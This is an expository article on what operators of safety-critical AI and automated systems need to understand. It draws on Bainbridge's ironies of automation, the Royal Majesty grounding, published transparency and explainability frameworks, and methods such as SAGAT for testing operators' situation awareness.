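# What operators of safety-critical AI systems need to understand, and how training, explanation and review provide it

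## What operators do when an AI system shares the work

In safety-critical work, such as flying an aircraft, directing air traffic, treating patients or running a power grid, a mistake can injure or kill people. Automated systems now do much of this work, and some of them use artificial intelligence (AI). Some systems only advise, such as a program that marks a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist to assess. Others, such as an autopilot, act while a person watches. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system during the work, such as a pilot, controller, clinician or driver. Designers and regulators also need to understand these systems, but they can usually take their time, while an operator may have only seconds.

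A supervisor of this kind draws on two things that psychologists distinguish, a mental model and situation awareness. A mental model is a person's lasting internal picture of how a system behaves, which the person uses to predict what it will do. A driver has a mental model of ordinary cruise control if he knows that it holds the car's speed on a hill but does not brake for a slower lorry ahead. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening now, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The same driver has it on the motorway when he sees the lorry, realises that cruise control is on and the gap is closing, and expects to have to brake. A driver who knows exactly what cruise control does may still lack situation awareness because he has forgotten that he switched it on. Finer classifications of an operator's understanding start from this distinction.

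### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the standard account of how automation affects the people who work with it. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may become, which is roughly the opposite of what the system's buyer expects.

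Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. But designers' own errors are a major source of operating problems, and designers can automate only the tasks they can think how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which nobody may have given much thought. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that practitioners of human factors engineering, which fits equipment and procedures to people, tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their own remedies would work without it.

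When an automatic system does the routine work, the operator must still monitor it and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Takeovers also usually come at a bad time, when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

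Taking over also requires thought, which Bainbridge said draws on two kinds of knowledge. The first, which she called long-term knowledge, is close to a mental model and grows through use and feedback on whether it worked. People forget what they seldom use, and they retain little classroom theory without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The second, which she called working storage, is nearer to situation awareness. It is the operator's running sense of the state of the process, made up of predictions and decisions already worked out rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator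 who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and must decide on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was the worse task, although it looks easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to force them to look, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

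A more basic problem is that operators must check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they can. It can apply fully specified rules faster than a person, to more variables and with more exact criteria, so operators cannot verify in real time that it is following the rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what basis they should overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators learn so little on the job.

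Most of this is Bainbridge's reasoning from other people's studies, and the experiments she reviewed had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when the environment was abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. Automation can therefore help operators understand a situation if it relieves them of the right work at the right time. The loss Bainbridge described is a strong tendency of supervisory work, but design can moderate it.

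### Out of the loop

Researchers later called this difficulty in resuming control the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". An operator who is in the loop repeatedly reads the situation, acts and sees the result. Automation removes the operator from that cycle, and when it fails, the operator is slower or worse at resuming control than someone who had been doing the work all along.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules supplied by specialists. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Possible explanations included faded skill, inattention, complacency, and a change in the feedback that reaches the operator, but Endsley and Kiris judged that the most likely cause of the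 lost awareness was the shift from active to passive processing. People seem to retain more of the situation when they work out an answer than when they receive one. The loss also depended heavily on how much control the operator had kept.

That last result matters for design because automation can be partial. As *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes, engineers traditionally assigned each task either to the human or to the machine, and only later considered intermediate arrangements that keep the operator involved. For example, a system might propose a course and wait for approval, or carry out the operator's plan. But operators who are involved may still not understand the automation, because Endsley's slides for SA Technologies list complexity and poor mental models as separate causes, and having a person approve each step removes neither.

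### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear and the officers held the proper certificates, but the ship was about 17 miles from where they thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

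The ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came apart. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading but does not properly account for sideways drift. The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, and its small screen showed SOL, meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check that mark and kept steering by the estimates. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off its track for more than 33 hours.

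On the evening of the second day, the chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not confirm it by eye in the glare of the setting sun but assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably a different one, many miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported unexpected lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action, and the ship grounded at about 22:25.

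The watch officers indicated in testimony that they understood the letters SOL and DR on the receiver and had seen them before, but they did not understand what the mode implied for the rest of the bridge equipment. The NTSB found a lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning capability, and thought it likely that the officers did not know the limits of the alarm they relied on. That alarm sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed data, the two positions were essentially identical and the alarm could not sound. The officers had learned from experience that bad GPS data made the radar map jump about and usually set off the alarm, so a steady map and a silent alarm seemed to mean a good position. This mental model was reasonable for brief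 interference but wrong for a lasting loss of signal.

None of them noticed that the mode was active, either. This was a failure of situation awareness, which could have happened even to an officer who knew the equipment perfectly. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally worked. The letters SOL and DR were much smaller than the ordinary status information, and the installer had not connected a loud external alarm, though the receiver had a switch for one. The display on the main console looked the same as before. Yet the officers went to the receiver every hour, read the coordinates off its screen and plotted them on a chart, apparently without attending to the letters. This closely matches Bainbridge's logbook example. Plotting only copied the receiver's estimate onto paper, so the plot was bound to agree with the console, even though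 it felt like a check. The NTSB added that the officers may have learned to disregard SOL and DR because the letters had appeared during every earlier spell of interference.

The master discovered that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles only when he had it checked after the ship ran aground. Company and Coast Guard representatives later found the parted cable. Investigators dated the failure from a printed log at the back of the bridge, which took its data from the receiver and had been recording impossible courses and an unchanging speed of 12.7 knots since the first afternoon. It took longer to establish why the autopilot had accepted bad data, because the explanation lay in what two manufacturers had assumed. The receiver's maker had assumed that other equipment would read the mark for invalid data, while the autopilot's maker had expected a failed receiver to send empty fields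 or a position that stopped changing. An officer could not have discovered this mismatch from anything on the bridge during the voyage, and nobody could say what to change on other ships without knowing about it.

The officers did not necessarily need a full understanding of their equipment to keep the ship off the shoal. A second radio navigation receiver on the same bridge was showing the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two. The depth alarm was at its harbour setting of 0 metres; at the usual 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Independent evidence can make up for much of what operators don't know about a machine, provided that somebody looks at it. The NTSB identified the probable causes as the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the company's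 training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw and heard. *On Your Watch*, a human-factors study of the same accident, concludes more broadly that computers on the bridge appear to have opened new pathways to breakdown.

### What a machine-learned system adds

The Royal Majesty carried conventional automation, not AI. Engineers had written every rule that its receiver and autopilot followed, so investigators could say exactly why the alarm stayed silent. For a machine-learned system, developers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, often millions or more, and a training procedure alters those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Supervising such a system involves all the difficulties that Bainbridge described, and three more.

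Such a system has no readable rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for a US defence research programme on explainable AI, compares deep neural networks, the layered structures behind most modern AI, with simple statistical models such as logistic regression. In its basic form, logistic regression attaches one weight to each input. According to the review, people who rely on the simple model can understand it and justify its results to others, but with deep networks they no longer can. Mueller and colleagues also point out that an algorithm specialists understand well may still be too complex for a layperson. The officers of the Royal Majesty could hardly have read their autopilot's source code, but somebody could. A learned system may have no line of code that shows when it will go wrong, so both developers and operators have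 to find out largely by testing and watching it.

An AI system's failures need not resemble human ones. People judge a colleague's reliability partly by how hard a case looks to them, so a radiologist who finds a scan clear expects another radiologist to find it clear too. That inference is unsafe with a learned system, because its errors depend on how a case relates to its training examples. A program that reads X-rays may do well on images that specialists find difficult but fail on easy ones from a scanner whose images differ slightly from those it was trained on. Conventional automation can also fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as by checking a position against a copy of itself, but an engineer can trace that failure to a rule and put a warning in the manual. Operators of a learned system have less to guide them, because their own sense of a case's difficulty may mislead them about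 when to check the output.

An update can leave an operator who has spent a year learning a system's weaknesses with a mental model of a version that is no longer running, and the screen may look exactly as it did the day before. The NTSB was already worried in 1997 that someone might change a ship's bridge software, perhaps inappropriately, during its working life. When engineers change a written rule, they can at least tell the operator which rule it was. Retraining can change a great many of a model's parameters at once, and a new version that makes fewer errors overall may still get wrong some cases that the old one got right. A developer can report test results for both versions but may be unable to list every situation in which they behave differently.

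## The kinds of understanding an operator can have

One way to classify an operator's understanding of a system is by when it applies. General understanding covers the system's purpose, abilities, limits and way of working across situations. Situational understanding covers what the system is doing now, why, its level of confidence and what it will do next. Retrospective understanding covers what the system did in a past event, why, and what should change. An operator who misunderstands how a ship's autopilot works lacks general understanding, and needs different help from one who understands the autopilot but has not noticed which mode it is in. Investigators may come to understand both the autopilot and its mode, but only after the ship has run aground. The three terms are working labels rather than standard ones, and researchers have divided the subject in several other ways.

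### The questions each kind answers

Suppose a hospital uses a machine-learned program that analyses patients' records and alerts staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor with general understanding knows, before any alert appears, what the program is for, what it can do, when it fails and how it works. For example, she may know that the hospital installed it to prompt an early examination of adults on ordinary wards, not to decide who receives antibiotics or to monitor children. She may also know that it usually gives several hours' warning but raises many false alarms after major surgery, which, like sepsis, can raise a patient's heart rate and temperature. And she may know that it combines vital signs with laboratory results but does not use nurses' typed notes.

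A person can know any one of these things without the others. The doctor could learn about the false alarms by answering enough of them, without knowing what causes them. Knowing how the program works lets her anticipate a failure she has never seen. For example, she can expect it to take no account of a nurse's typed note that a patient is suddenly confused, which can be an early sign of sepsis. A doctor who knows exactly how accurate the program is but not what it is for may misuse it, such as by being reassured when no alert appears on a children's ward.

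Situational understanding concerns a particular alert. For example, the operator knows that the program flagged a 70-year-old man because his breathing is fast and his blood pressure is falling. The operator also knows that the program is using a blood test from twelve hours ago and will recalculate the risk when the next result arrives.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review written largely with military operations in mind, includes a scheme that separates four kinds of uncertainty. The data may be old, missing or contradictory, like the twelve-hour-old test. The program's reading of the data may be wrong, because fast breathing and low blood pressure have other causes. Its forecast may be wrong even if its reading is right. The treatment the doctor chooses may not help. A single percentage for how sure the program is does not show her which of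 these is in doubt.

The next day, the staff learn that the patient was bleeding internally and had no infection. They can now ask what the program did and why, and they may find that the fall in blood pressure accounted for most of the alert. They can also ask what should change. They might change the program, or they might equally add a rule that whoever answers an alert also checks for bleeding.

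General understanding is close to a mental model, but a mental model can be wrong, and only the accurate part counts as understanding. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a clear picture of how their equipment behaved when satellite data went bad, and it misled them. Situational understanding covers only part of situation awareness. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) treats what a user knows about an AI system's behaviour as a subset of what she needs to know about the situation. The doctor must also know how the patient looks and whether intensive care has a free bed. *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, the abstract of a conference talk, lists awareness of teamwork separately from awareness of the task and of the AI agent. The patient may die if nobody knows who is supposed to answer the alert, even though that is not knowledge about the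 program.

The kinds of understanding also support one another. Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher who developed the most widely used model of situation awareness, explains that mental models direct people's attention to relevant information and help them combine it. A doctor who knows how heavily the program depends on blood tests will check the date of the last one. Operators also need to update their general understanding from experience on the job and from what people learn after events, because, as Endsley notes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), users may not notice that an AI system has changed.

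### How published schemes divide the subject

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on why people rely on automation too much or too little. They grouped the information that can support trust under three headings from earlier work by Lee and Moray. Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past operation, its reliability and its predictability. Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers developed it, and whether people are using it as intended.

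These headings correspond roughly to the parts of general understanding, although performance also includes what the system is doing now. Lee and See pointed out that people use what they know under one heading to infer things under another. An operator who has watched a system for months may form a theory of how it works, and one who knows how it works can estimate how well it will perform. They argued that trust based on several of these headings can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile.

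*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes three levels of situational information that a display should give someone who supervises a robot or software agent. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 covers its predictions of the likely consequences and the chance of success, with any uncertainty about them.

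Chen and colleagues drew partly on Lee's work but used "purpose" in a different sense. Their example is an unmanned vehicle's current purpose, such as detecting threats along a route, whereas Lee and See meant the designers' reasons for building the system. An operator could know that a vehicle is searching for threats without knowing that its designers intended it only for paved roads.

The levels follow the three steps of situation awareness in Endsley's model, where each step builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues allowed a display to skip a level. They suggested that an operator in a hurry may decide well enough from the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning in between.

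Sanneman and Shah applied the same model to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to their users. Their level 1 covers what a system did or is doing, and level 2 covers why. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change to produce a different outcome. They put the system's goals at level 2 because goals help to explain actions, whereas Chen and colleagues had put them at level 1. They also added counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if something had been different) to level 3. For the sepsis alert, a counterfactual might be that the program would not have raised the alert if the patient's blood pressure had been normal.

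The doctor also learns something about other patients from a counterfactual, so level 3 extends into general understanding. Sanneman and Shah warn that a level 2 explanation does not necessarily do this, because the reason for one decision may not be enough to predict the next. In their scheme, the level of a piece of information depends on the question it answers. A route that a planning program has just produced is level 1 because it is the program's output. The same route is level 3 when it appears on the screen of a robot already following it, because it shows where the robot will go.

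### Transparency and explainability

In the conference talk *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) makes a different distinction, between explainability and transparency, based mainly on timing. She describes explainability as often backward-looking, focused on why, and separate from the system's actions and outputs. Transparency operates in real time, covers much more, and is part of the operator's normal display. Her list of what people need to understand begins with what the system does and does not know about the situation and ends with whether it can handle present and coming conditions, "or do I need to intervene?"

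The National Academies' committee made much the same distinction but treated both as parts of a broader "system transparency". Display transparency gives operators a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability gives backward-looking information about the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee thought that operators in fast-moving work will base their decisions mainly on the display, while explanations will mostly improve their mental models and so help them next time. When operators have time to read an explanation, it may affect the decision itself.

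This was a judgement, not an experimental finding, and the committee reported that researchers disagreed about it. Some expect operators to need more live information when systems learn, because the operators' mental models will often be out of date. Others think operators in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate such information, so they must get it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. The National Academies called for research on when operators should get each kind of information.

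Timing is an awkward criterion when a system only advises. A doctor reads the reason for a sepsis alert after the program has finished its calculation but before she decides what to do, so the explanation can still inform her decision. The committee allowed for this case by accepting that people can absorb explanations before a decision if the workload permits.

The table compares the published schemes with the working labels. "No separate place" means that a scheme does not treat the question separately, though information under another heading may help to answer it.

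| Operator's question | Lee and See | Chen and colleagues | Sanneman and Shah | Endsley and the National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: what is it for? | Purpose | No separate place; current goals at level 1 | No separate place; current goals at level 2 | Transparency |
| General: what can it do, and when does it fail? | Performance | No separate place | Level 3, through "what if" answers | Transparency |
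| General: how does it work? | Process | No separate place | Level 2, in part and for single decisions | Explainability |
| Situational: what is it doing? | Performance | Level 1 | Level 1 | Transparency |
| Situational: why? | Process | Level 2 | Level 2 | Either, depending on timing |
| Situational: how sure is it? | No separate place | Level 3 | Level 3 | Transparency |
| Situational: what will it do next? | Performance (predictability) | Level 3 | Level 3 | Transparency |
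| Retrospective: what did it do, and why? | Performance, for past operation | No separate place | Levels 1 and 2 | Explainability |
| Retrospective: what should change? | No separate place | No separate place | Level 3, for changes to the system's inputs or model | No separate place |

The schemes overlap most on the present moment, where nearly all of them cover what the system is doing, why, and what comes next. This overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Chen and colleagues and Sanneman and Shah both built on Endsley's model and so were likely to arrive at similar questions. None of the schemes properly covers what people should change after an event, probably because they were developed for designing displays and explanations, and much of what needs changing lies outside the machine.

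Researchers agree less on the vocabulary than on the questions. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, collects published definitions and finds that both "explainability" and "interpretability" are defined as how well humans can understand an AI system's decisions. In Verhagen's own framework, first published with two colleagues in 2021, a system is transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies that information. By these definitions, Sanneman and Shah's level 1 is transparency, level 2 is explainability, and level 3 can be either.

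Suppose a firefighting robot's display shows that the robot is turning left because the corridor ahead is blocked. Endsley would call both the turn and the reason transparency, because they appear live on the operator's screen. Chen and colleagues would also call them transparency, at levels 1 and 2. Sanneman and Shah would call both explanations, since they use that word even for information about inputs and outputs. Verhagen would call the turn transparency and the reason explainability. A designer who reads that "transparency helps operators" therefore needs to find out what those operators saw.

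Researchers disagree on whether transparency is a property of the display or of the person using it. Chen and colleagues define it as a quality of an interface. A report by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, cites their model but defines transparency as the operator's awareness of an agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention. If a distracted operator misses everything on a display, the display can still be transparent under the first definition, but it has provided no transparency under the second. Defining transparency as awareness also makes the claim that transparency improves awareness true by definition.

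It is safer to use "transparency" and "explanation" for information, and "understanding" for what the operator learns from it. Agent transparency then means displaying a system's state, goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty during operation. An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output or action, so a reason shown on a live display is both transparency and explanation. With these definitions, experiments on transparency can test whether a given display improved understanding, without assuming that it did.

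### Trust, AI literacy and available explanations

Understanding is knowledge, so it differs from trust, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In their account, information and experience shape a person's beliefs about the automation, beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, which the person acts on if circumstances allow. Understanding belongs among the beliefs, near the start of this sequence. An operator can understand a system, trust it, and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

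Operators can also rely on trust instead of understanding. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. People may come to trust a system by analysis, by analogy or largely by feeling. A doctor might trust the sepsis program because her hospital approved it, or because its messages sound like a specialist's, while knowing nothing about its errors. If the hospital tested the program properly, her trust might even match its overall reliability, but it would be the same for every patient. To trust its alerts more on a medical ward than after surgery, she needs to know something about its limits.

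An operator who understands that a system is unreliable should trust it less, so Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. Finding that a new display raised trust therefore does not show that operators understood the system better. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues observed that human-factors research often looked at AI from only one of a few angles, such as transparency or trust treated as a single state.

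AI literacy is knowledge about AI as a technology. An AI-literate doctor knows that machine-learned programs depend on the examples used to train them, and that a program can give a wrong answer with a high stated probability. This doesn't tell her whether the developers of this sepsis program trained it on patients like hers, but it should prompt her to ask. Conversely, a nurse who has answered hundreds of the program's alerts may know very well how it behaves without being able to say what machine learning is. Taking a general course on AI is therefore no evidence that staff understand the system on their ward, although it may help them learn about it faster.

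The availability of an explanation is even weaker evidence of understanding. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes explainable AI as a technical input whose psychological output is a shared mental model, a picture of the work that team members have in common. The explanation does come first, but it may not produce a shared model. For more than a day, the officers of the Royal Majesty missed letters on the receiver's screen that would have warned them. An operator has to notice the information, make sense of it and connect it with the decision at hand.

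The review suggests that someone checking a system that flags anomalies would need more than a chart of the factors that most influenced a result. They would also need to know the system's current objective, its weaknesses with this type of data, and which judgements it leaves to people. But more information is not always better. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could trace the chain of rules behind its advice. The National Academies' committee considered such traces helpful but unsatisfactory, because they reflected a narrow view of what makes a good explanation for a person. It noted that, at worst, systems produce long accounts of their whole reasoning in terms the reader doesn't understand.

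An explanation can also make people more willing to accept an output without making them better at judging it. The committee cited studies from before 2020 in which explanations increased trust at the risk of over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs), even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information.

### Three hard cases

An operator can understand an AI system's limits without understanding how it works. For example, a radiologist who has used an AI program for two years can usually predict which scans it will get wrong, but she can't say why. Prediction is much of what an operator needs, and *Ironies of artificial intelligence* argues that users of machine-learned systems have to build their mental models through experience anyway, though they often build them incorrectly. Suppose the radiologist has noticed that the program does badly on patients from one clinic, when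 the real cause is that clinic's old scanner. Her rule works until the clinic replaces the scanner or another hospital buys the same model of scanner. If she knew the cause, she would know when to drop the rule. But someone who has read a correct explanation of one error may still be unable to predict the next. Whether operators generally need to know how a system works inside is a separate question.

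A pilot may be able to describe every mode of her autopilot from memory and still not notice that it has left the mode she selected. She has general understanding but lacks situational understanding. A clearer display or a trained habit of checking the mode might help her, but another lesson on the autopilot's design will not. She may also not realise that she is missing anything. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own ratings of it. It also cites a 2023 survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported increased complacency. Both could be true, since Autopilot gives drivers more chance to look around but makes doing so seem less necessary. But these self-reports are poor evidence of what drivers know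 at a given moment.

Accident statistics seldom distinguish this pilot from one who never learned the modes. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a study of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and interacting with it correctly. That description covers both the pilot who needs instruction and the one who needs a better view of the present state.

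The last case is an operator who learns the true cause of a failure too late to act on it. Nobody found the Royal Majesty's parted antenna cable until it was too late to help that voyage. If an officer had found it a few seconds before the ship ran aground, he would have had situational understanding but not actual control, which is the ability to change the outcome in the time available.

Knowledge that comes too late to help one ship can still protect the next, but only if someone generalises from it correctly. An officer who concluded that antenna cables come loose would inspect the cable, but could still be unprepared for a receiver that lost its signal for another reason. The more useful lesson was that the autopilot would keep steering by estimated positions without raising an alarm. Even that would no longer hold if the manufacturer changed the autopilot's software to reject invalid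 data.

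## How an operator's understanding is tested

An examiner aboard the Royal Majesty could have reached opposite conclusions about its officers, depending on what he asked. They could probably have explained the warning letters on the receiver, but would have been wrong about when the position alarm would sound and whether the receiver was using satellites at that moment. If he had asked only whether they felt they understood their equipment, he might have been satisfied.

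Researchers use versions of all these questions and also watch what operators do with a system's advice. These methods can give conflicting results, so a claim that training or a display "improved understanding" means little unless the reader knows which test the operators took.

### Predicting outputs and naming failures

In a prediction task, the tester shows an operator new cases, asks what the system will do with each, and compares her answers with what it does. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe this as a quick way to learn about a person's mental model, but advise testers to also ask how confident she is and why she expects that result. Her reasons matter because she can predict correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a radiologist might think the system makes errors at one clinic because of its patients, when the cause is the clinic's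 old scanner. Her predictions will be good until the scanner is moved to another clinic.

The choice of cases largely determines what the task measures. A skilled radiologist can often predict a good program's output just by reading the scan, because both are usually right. Only the cases the program gets wrong show whether she understands the program and not only the medicine. If a system is right 90% of the time, an operator who always predicts that it will be right gets an overall score of 90% without knowing anything about its weaknesses. A useful test therefore scores the failures separately and includes similar cases from both sides of the error boundary, the line between cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong. For a sepsis alert, these might be two patients with the same fast pulse and raised temperature, one of whom had major surgery the day before.

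It is harder to name failures without seeing any cases. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people whether they can imagine circumstances in which the system might produce errors, wrong answers or bad decisions. The answers show which weaknesses an operator can bring to mind unprompted, as she must at work. But she may leave out a dangerous case that she would recognise on sight, or fill her list with generic guesses such as "when the data are bad". The tester also needs to know how the system actually fails to mark the answers. That knowledge is incomplete for a machine-learned system, so an unexpected answer may be wrong or may identify a failure the tester didn't know about.

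Testers can also ask an operator to explain how the system works and compare her account with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with a short expert explanation of cruise control, which they break down into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The share of these that also appears in a learner's explanation roughly measures how complete her mental model is. Explaining something also helps people learn it, so operators who explain a system before and after a course may improve partly because of the first test. A study of the course therefore needs a comparison group that takes both tests without the course.

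These methods do not always give the same result. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it. They recommend using more than one method, and treat the idea that good performance reveals a good mental model as a hypothesis to test. Of these tests, predicting failures is the closest to an operator's job, but the tester learns more from her explanation when conditions are likely to change.

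### Freezing the simulation

The usual test of what an operator knows at a given moment is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays, and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter can then check the answers against the true state of the simulation. For example, *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024) describes an experiment on nuclear plant operation in which participants had to write down approximate pressures and temperatures and the state of valves and pumps, then judge the condition of the reactor and locate the fault.

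An operator could answer all those questions correctly and still misunderstand an AI system that was helping to run the plant. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) therefore adapted SAGAT to ask about a robot working alongside a person. The questions covered what the robot was doing, which features of the situation its decisions took into account, what it would do next, and what it would do if its inputs were different. The last two required the person to make predictions about the robot partway through the task.

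SAGAT has more evidence behind it than other measures of situation awareness. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that researchers expected between two conditions, such as two displays, in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure was 94% in the 64 studies that used the method as intended, with freezes during the scenario, separate analysis of each level or question, and enough participants. Both percentages would be too high if researchers tended not to publish studies that found no difference.

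A SAGAT score means little outside the scenario that produced it. The questions have to suit the task, so researchers write new ones for each study. For that reason, *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a systematic review, could not combine the results of five SAGAT studies. The review did not recommend any instrument as most suitable. Moens and colleagues also report a study of nursing students in which SAGAT's internal consistency, meaning how far its questions agree with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A hospital can use SAGAT to compare two displays in the same simulated emergency, but it should not use 70% as the same pass mark on every ward.

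Blanking the displays stops people from looking up the answers, but a pilot who does not remember an altitude may still know exactly where to read it. Some researchers hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays, and on that view a test of one person's memory misses part of it. The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the simulation running and the displays visible, and measures the speed and accuracy of the operator's answers. She can put off a question until she is less busy, though, which may make her awareness seem better than it is. According to Moens and colleagues, SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. In one review it harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found such harm. Other reviews did judge SAGAT intrusive, and *A Review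 of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) notes that freezes are hard to build into real-world exercises.

Performance alone does not reliably show how aware an operator is, so the questions are still needed. An operator can do well by luck, or because nothing went wrong that day. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. Some earlier estimates may have been too high. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticised a 2019 synthesis by Endsley for selecting and scoring results by statistical significance, which inflates the apparent strength of an association.

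### Satisfaction and the illusion of explanatory depth

Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them takes much less effort than any of these tests. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. They measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate statements about the explanation, such as that it has enough detail, seems complete, and lets them judge when to trust the system.

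People often feel they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Someone may be confident that they know how a zip fastener works, then find they cannot write down what makes the teeth lock together. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a term from work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002. People mistake familiarity with a device and what it does for knowledge of how it works. Hoffman and colleagues note that people can correct this mistake by trying to set out their reasoning. A satisfaction questionnaire usually doesn't prompt them to do this, because they rate the explanation right after reading it, when it is fresh and seems to make sense.

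To test their questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few people. This suggests that readers can tell a careful explanation from a poor one. It does not show that people who gave higher ratings understood more, because the comparison used only ratings. A fluent, detailed explanation with one important error might also have scored well.

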